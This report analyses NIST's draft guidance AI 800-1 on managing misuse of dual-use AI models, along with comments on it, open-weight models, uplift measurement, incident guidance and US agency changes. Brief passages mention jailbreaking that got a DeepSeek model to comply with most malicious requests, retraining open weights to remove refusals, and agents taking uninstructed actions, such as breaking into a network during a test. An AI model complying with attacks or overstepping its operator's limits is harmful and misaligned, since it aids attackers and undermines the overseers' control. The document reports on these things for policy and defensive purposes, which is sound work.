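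The Chamber had asked NIST to make clear that developers need not publish their records, since details of how they manage misuse could help attackers. In the second draft, NIST says the records may be for internal use or for sharing, and that developers can choose to share sensitive ones only with national security authorities. CDT then objected that NIST had not explained the purpose of each record. A record for a company's own engineers needs a different form from one for outsiders, and vague documents often help neither. The Center for AI Policy also asked which records developers should share beyond their public reports. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* called for more specific advice on threat profiles, risk thresholds and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

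CDT also wanted independent experts involved throughout the process, because a developer's own staff have a stake in the outcome. NIST already lists independence as a factor in choosing red teams and suggests independent experts for some cyber estimates, but for threat profiles it asks only for expert opinion. CDT added that the experts should include social scientists. The likely behavior of people who might launch large-scale cyber attacks is as relevant to a threat profile as the model's capabilities.

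Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) wrote *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* as individual researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford. They argued that risk estimates were still too unreliable for deciding whether a developer should release a model, and they preferred capability thresholds. A developer would decide in advance which abilities are dangerous enough to need particular safeguards, then release a model only if it lacked those abilities or the safeguards were ready. One such threshold might be the ability to break into a defended company network without human help.

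Capability thresholds have two advantages here. Tests can measure an ability more reliably than anyone can estimate its effect on crime, and Murray and colleagues later found that experts disagreed most about the most capable models. A capability threshold also does not move when a rival releases a new model, which avoids the problem of small increases adding up. However, somebody still has to decide which abilities are too dangerous, and Schuett and colleagues thought risk estimates should inform that choice.

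NIST dropped the old risk thresholds from the second draft but only partly adopted this alternative. Developers have to justify the safeguards they choose for each capability, but they don't have to decide in advance which test result would make those safeguards necessary. The Center for AI Policy called for levels set before measurement, which would close that gap. Without them, a developer can see its model's results and then decide that they are acceptable.

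### Models that anyone can download

Most of the safeguards in Appendix E depend on the developer controlling the model. Once the weights are public, users can run the model on their own computers, where the developer has no account to monitor, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The AI Alliance told NIST that the initial draft's advice on withdrawing access, monitoring use and moderating behaviour after release was "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models". SIIA thought managing misuse risk before release would be extremely difficult for any developer, and even harder, "if not impossible", for developers of open models.

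The AI Alliance suggested that these developers test models for misuse and adjust them before release, supply safety tools to the companies that build on the models, and collect reports of problems. It also argued that openness improves safety because anyone can look for weaknesses, and cited the US government's cybersecurity agency on the value of open models for defence. A small hospital that would never get early access to a restricted model could use an open one to check its own systems.

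Schuett and colleagues also wanted NIST to treat open models differently, but with more caution. They acknowledged the benefits for research, outside scrutiny and competition, but recommended a more thorough risk assessment before developers open-sourced any highly capable model, because a developer can't take back an open model or keep it from particular people. They also said developers should not open-source a model more capable than all existing ones. Stanford HAI, by contrast, asked NIST to state that its guidelines should not discourage open release without evidence of marginal risk.

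NIST accommodated open models in the second draft without adopting Schuett and colleagues' limit. The draft suggests offering a model through an API before publishing its weights. It also tells developers who can't reduce access to a current release to plan how cases of misuse will shape later ones. The Center for AI Policy still wanted an appendix with examples of how to release models at different levels of openness. Such an appendix could have shown which safeguards remain useful at each level, which developers using Appendix E have to work out themselves.

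Recent evidence suggests that restrictions on closed models delay attackers for only a limited time. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year. If that holds, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model in December will be available in a downloadable model by the following summer. A staged release would then give defenders roughly half a year to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model that no one could restrict. That is plenty of time for a company that patches every week, but it is little help to one running software that no longer gets patches.

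The choice of training data is a safeguard that stays with a model after release. NIST lists data filtering among its general safeguards, with examples from biology and sexual abuse imagery, but does not discuss it in Appendix E. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot has since tried filtering against cyber misuse by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%.

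Filtering therefore doubled the share of the test that the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor. It likely removed so little because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the model for everyone. These results come from a single test and don't show how easily someone could restore the missing skill by training the public weights on the material Moonshot left out.

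Moonshot released the model on 23 October and, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published the weights on 4 November. NIST suggests this order, but 12 days is very little time to learn how people misuse a model, and far too little for most defenders to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

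## What became of the draft and its ideas

### Still a draft

As of early December 2026, no final version of NIST AI 800-1 can be found, nor any notice withdrawing it. NIST still included the second draft in a list of current drafts dated 2 March 2026. The list is weak evidence of the agency's plans, because NIST doesn't seem to remove old entries. It also includes the initial draft, which the second one replaced, and a 2021 draft on bias in AI that NIST finished the following year.

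None of NIST's 20 latest AI announcements, which run to 24 November 2026, is about a final version or a withdrawal. Officials may have dropped the draft, postponed it or kept working on it. It is safest to treat the text as a proposal from January 2025.

### New president, new names

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the draft, and the same day revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that had led to the draft. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under that order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy.

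NIST updated its announcement of the draft on 4 February and kept inviting comments until 15 March. Organisations that wrote near the deadline were therefore advising an administration that had already cancelled the order calling for the guidelines.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes part of CAISI's new job as developing guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems. That is narrower than managing misuse, since criminals can buy access to a model that is well protected against theft. But Lutnick also told CAISI to evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with cybersecurity as one example.

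The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still addressed cyber attacks, warning that the most powerful models might create new national security risks in this area. It put CAISI in charge of working with developers to evaluate the models for these risks. It also called for evaluations of foreign AI systems and for better government responses to AI incidents. CAISI's later work follows these instructions more closely than it follows the seven objectives of AI 800-1.

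CAISI's name changed again in autumn 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By 30 September 2026, NIST had retitled its long-standing web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, reports on NASA's rush to change its communications and digital systems.

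NIST's recent documents use "superintelligence" (SI) as the new term for AI, so an ordinary coding agent counts as an SI agent. This is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The centre has been renamed, but according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is still industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial models, as it was under Biden.

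### Later documents with similar numbers

NIST has published three more documents in the AI 800 series and has since started a new series for SI. None of them is a final version of AI 800-1.

| Number | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing deliberate misuse of dual-use models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Initial draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
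| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Published early 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Following AI systems after release | Published early 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Evaluating uplift | Initial draft, November 2026; comments due 22 February 2027 |

AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 develop the second draft's ideas about measurement. NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI tests are only beginning to emerge. AI 800-2 applies to language models in general, so it can help someone run a set of hacking challenges properly but isn't a guide to cyber risk.

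AI 800-3 explains that a model's accuracy on the tasks in a test can differ from its accuracy on the wider range of similar tasks. Executive Gov reports that NIST wants evaluators to calculate the two differently. This affects every capture-the-flag score. Suppose a model reliably solves 12 of 20 challenges, for a score of 60%. If the 20 are a random sample of a much larger set, the usual approximation puts the model's success rate on the whole set between about 39% and 81%. Adding new challenges would narrow that range much more than rerunning the same 20.

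NIST suggests generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate the skill of the AI models and the difficulty of the tasks together. A simple version looks like this, where *p* is the probability that a given model solves a given task:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model's ability − task's difficulty

If a new model's ability is one unit higher than its predecessor's, its chance of success rises from 50% to 73% on one task but from 10% to 23% on a harder one. The same improvement looks like a gain of 23 or 13 points, depending on which task the evaluator picked. This method makes scores from different tests easier to compare, but it can't make the tasks realistic, so NIST's earlier warning about competition puzzles still applies.

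AI 800-4 covers what happens after release, which is also the subject of the second draft's sixth objective. NIST used workshops with practitioners and a literature review to describe current practices and difficulties.

### The draft on uplift

SP 2400-801 may be the most direct continuation of the second draft's ideas. CAISSI released it for comment on 24 November 2026, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. The title shows that its subject is how to evaluate uplift, which is much narrower than everything a developer should do about misuse. Readers could easily mistake it for AI 800-1 under a new number, because NIST renumbered its guide to attacks on AI systems from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102.

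Guidance on this was overdue, because the second draft relies on uplift without defining it and uses the word for more than one comparison. An invented example shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose four similar groups of novices attempt the same hacking exercise:

- 10% succeed with no special tools.
- 20% succeed with a free hacking toolkit.
- 30% succeed with the toolkit and an AI model that is already available.
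- 36% succeed with the toolkit and a new model.

The new model raises novices' success rate by 26 percentage points over working without tools, 16 points over the toolkit and 6 points over the existing model. A journalist could accurately report that it more than triples novices' success, and its developer that it improves on the existing model by a fifth. Only the comparison with the existing model estimates what the release adds when that model is already available.

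A study for Appendix E would therefore need a group with the best existing model, as well as a group without AI. It should also report each group's success rate, because NIST's calculation uses ratios. Few studies can include so many groups, so an evaluator may have to choose between measuring what one release adds and tracking AI's total effect.

NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI bodies that the US centre founded in 2024, defines uplift studies more loosely, as comparisons with a "status quo", with the internet as an example. In 2023, internet access without AI reasonably matched what an attacker had. By late 2026, an attacker can download a capable model, so an evaluator has to say which year's tools the comparison group may use.

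The US centre also uses the word "uplift" for benefits. In March 2026, when the centre agreed to work with the nonprofit OpenMined on secure evaluation, NIST named "workforce or productivity uplift" as one effect the work might help people measure. In this wider sense, a trial of how much faster a hospital's security staff patch their systems with AI is also an uplift study. Evaluators could usefully study both harms and benefits for the same model, because a tool that doubles the speed of attackers and quadruples the speed of defenders is very different from one that helps only attackers. The second draft's equations for added harm have no term for the help a model gives defenders.

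### From misuse to incidents

NIST has also moved into an area that the second draft deliberately left out. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST's CAISI wrote in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, is about AI agents that do things nobody told them to do. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. If an attacker directed the agent, the event doesn't count.

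The October guidance would apply, for example, if an agent broke into a real company's network during a test because it had misjudged the limits of its task. The guidance is close to what MIRI asked for in 2024 on accidents and misalignment, though it covers the response to incidents more than their causes.

The ten practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. An organisation should monitor its agents, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity and check that its containment works before it lets an agent continue. It should then contact the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices are voluntary, as AI 800-1 is, but the separate practice on notifying the government is firmer than any of the second draft's recommendations to developers, who could largely choose what to disclose.

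NIST's work on incidents still includes misuse. More than 400 people attended a workshop in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers misuse alongside malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Those responsibilities matter in a cyber attack that uses a model through another company's product, because the developer may see only the prompts, while the deployer knows the customer and the victim has the evidence of the break-in.

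### Similar ideas in law

Some of the second draft's central ideas also appear in state law, though in a different form. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. NIST had removed its request for thresholds nine months earlier, so on this point the binding law is stricter than the voluntary guidelines.

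The law also contains a kind of marginal-risk test, which excludes the risk from information a model provides if people can get much the same information publicly from a source other than a foundation model. In the dispute over baselines, this is a pre-AI baseline. A developer can cite a hacking manual on the open web but not a rival's model, whereas NIST's second draft would let the developer consider both. Lawmakers may not have taken the idea from NIST, since it was already common in the debate over open models.

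SB 53 is also much narrower than Appendix E in that it defines a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, which has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could qualify, but a model that added $1 billion a year to losses from ordinary cybercrime through 100,000 small frauds would not. NIST's first estimation method is meant for that kind of cumulative harm.

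### The centre's own cyber tests

The US centre has tested models for hacking ability since before the second draft came out. In December 2024 it reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best of the older models it used for comparison. o1 solved every challenge that any of the older models could, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could. NIST recommended a similar comparison the following month. A developer can learn little about crime from three extra solutions, but can use them to decide where to look for new abilities.

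After the Action Plan, CAISI's published tests focused more on Chinese models. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one of the DeepSeek models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

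Both results matter to an attacker. The American models were better at hacking, but anyone could download DeepSeek's weights, and its model had weak safeguards against harmful requests. For a criminal whom OpenAI or Anthropic would have blocked, the weaker model could be more useful. Ranking the two countries' models by skill doesn't show this, and it doesn't measure marginal risk. To measure marginal risk, the evaluator would have to compare the DeepSeek model with the best model that was already free to download.

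Cyber remained part of the centre's work in 2026. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from March, lists assessments of "dual-use capabilities" in cyber, chemical and biological domains among the centre's tasks. The term comes from Biden's order and stayed in use after the order ended. In April the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model.

### Leadership and publication

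By the summer, the centre's public reports on models had stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, says Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer published its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre was also short of leaders and money. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

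Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. An earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relays an article in The Information from 12 October. It describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

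Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

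The centre still publishes some documents. It co-wrote the October guidance on incidents three weeks before the story appeared and released the uplift draft 16 days afterwards. NIST's cybersecurity programme also released a draft guide to attacks on AI agents on 9 November (NIST, 2026). But these documents are about methods, and Congress had asked about results for particular models.

The lack of results makes the method in Appendix E harder to use, because a developer can't judge what its model adds without knowing what existing models can do. Companies have little reason to publish tests that make their products look dangerous. Much of the public evidence now comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, including the 1 December results for two OpenAI models on a defended network.
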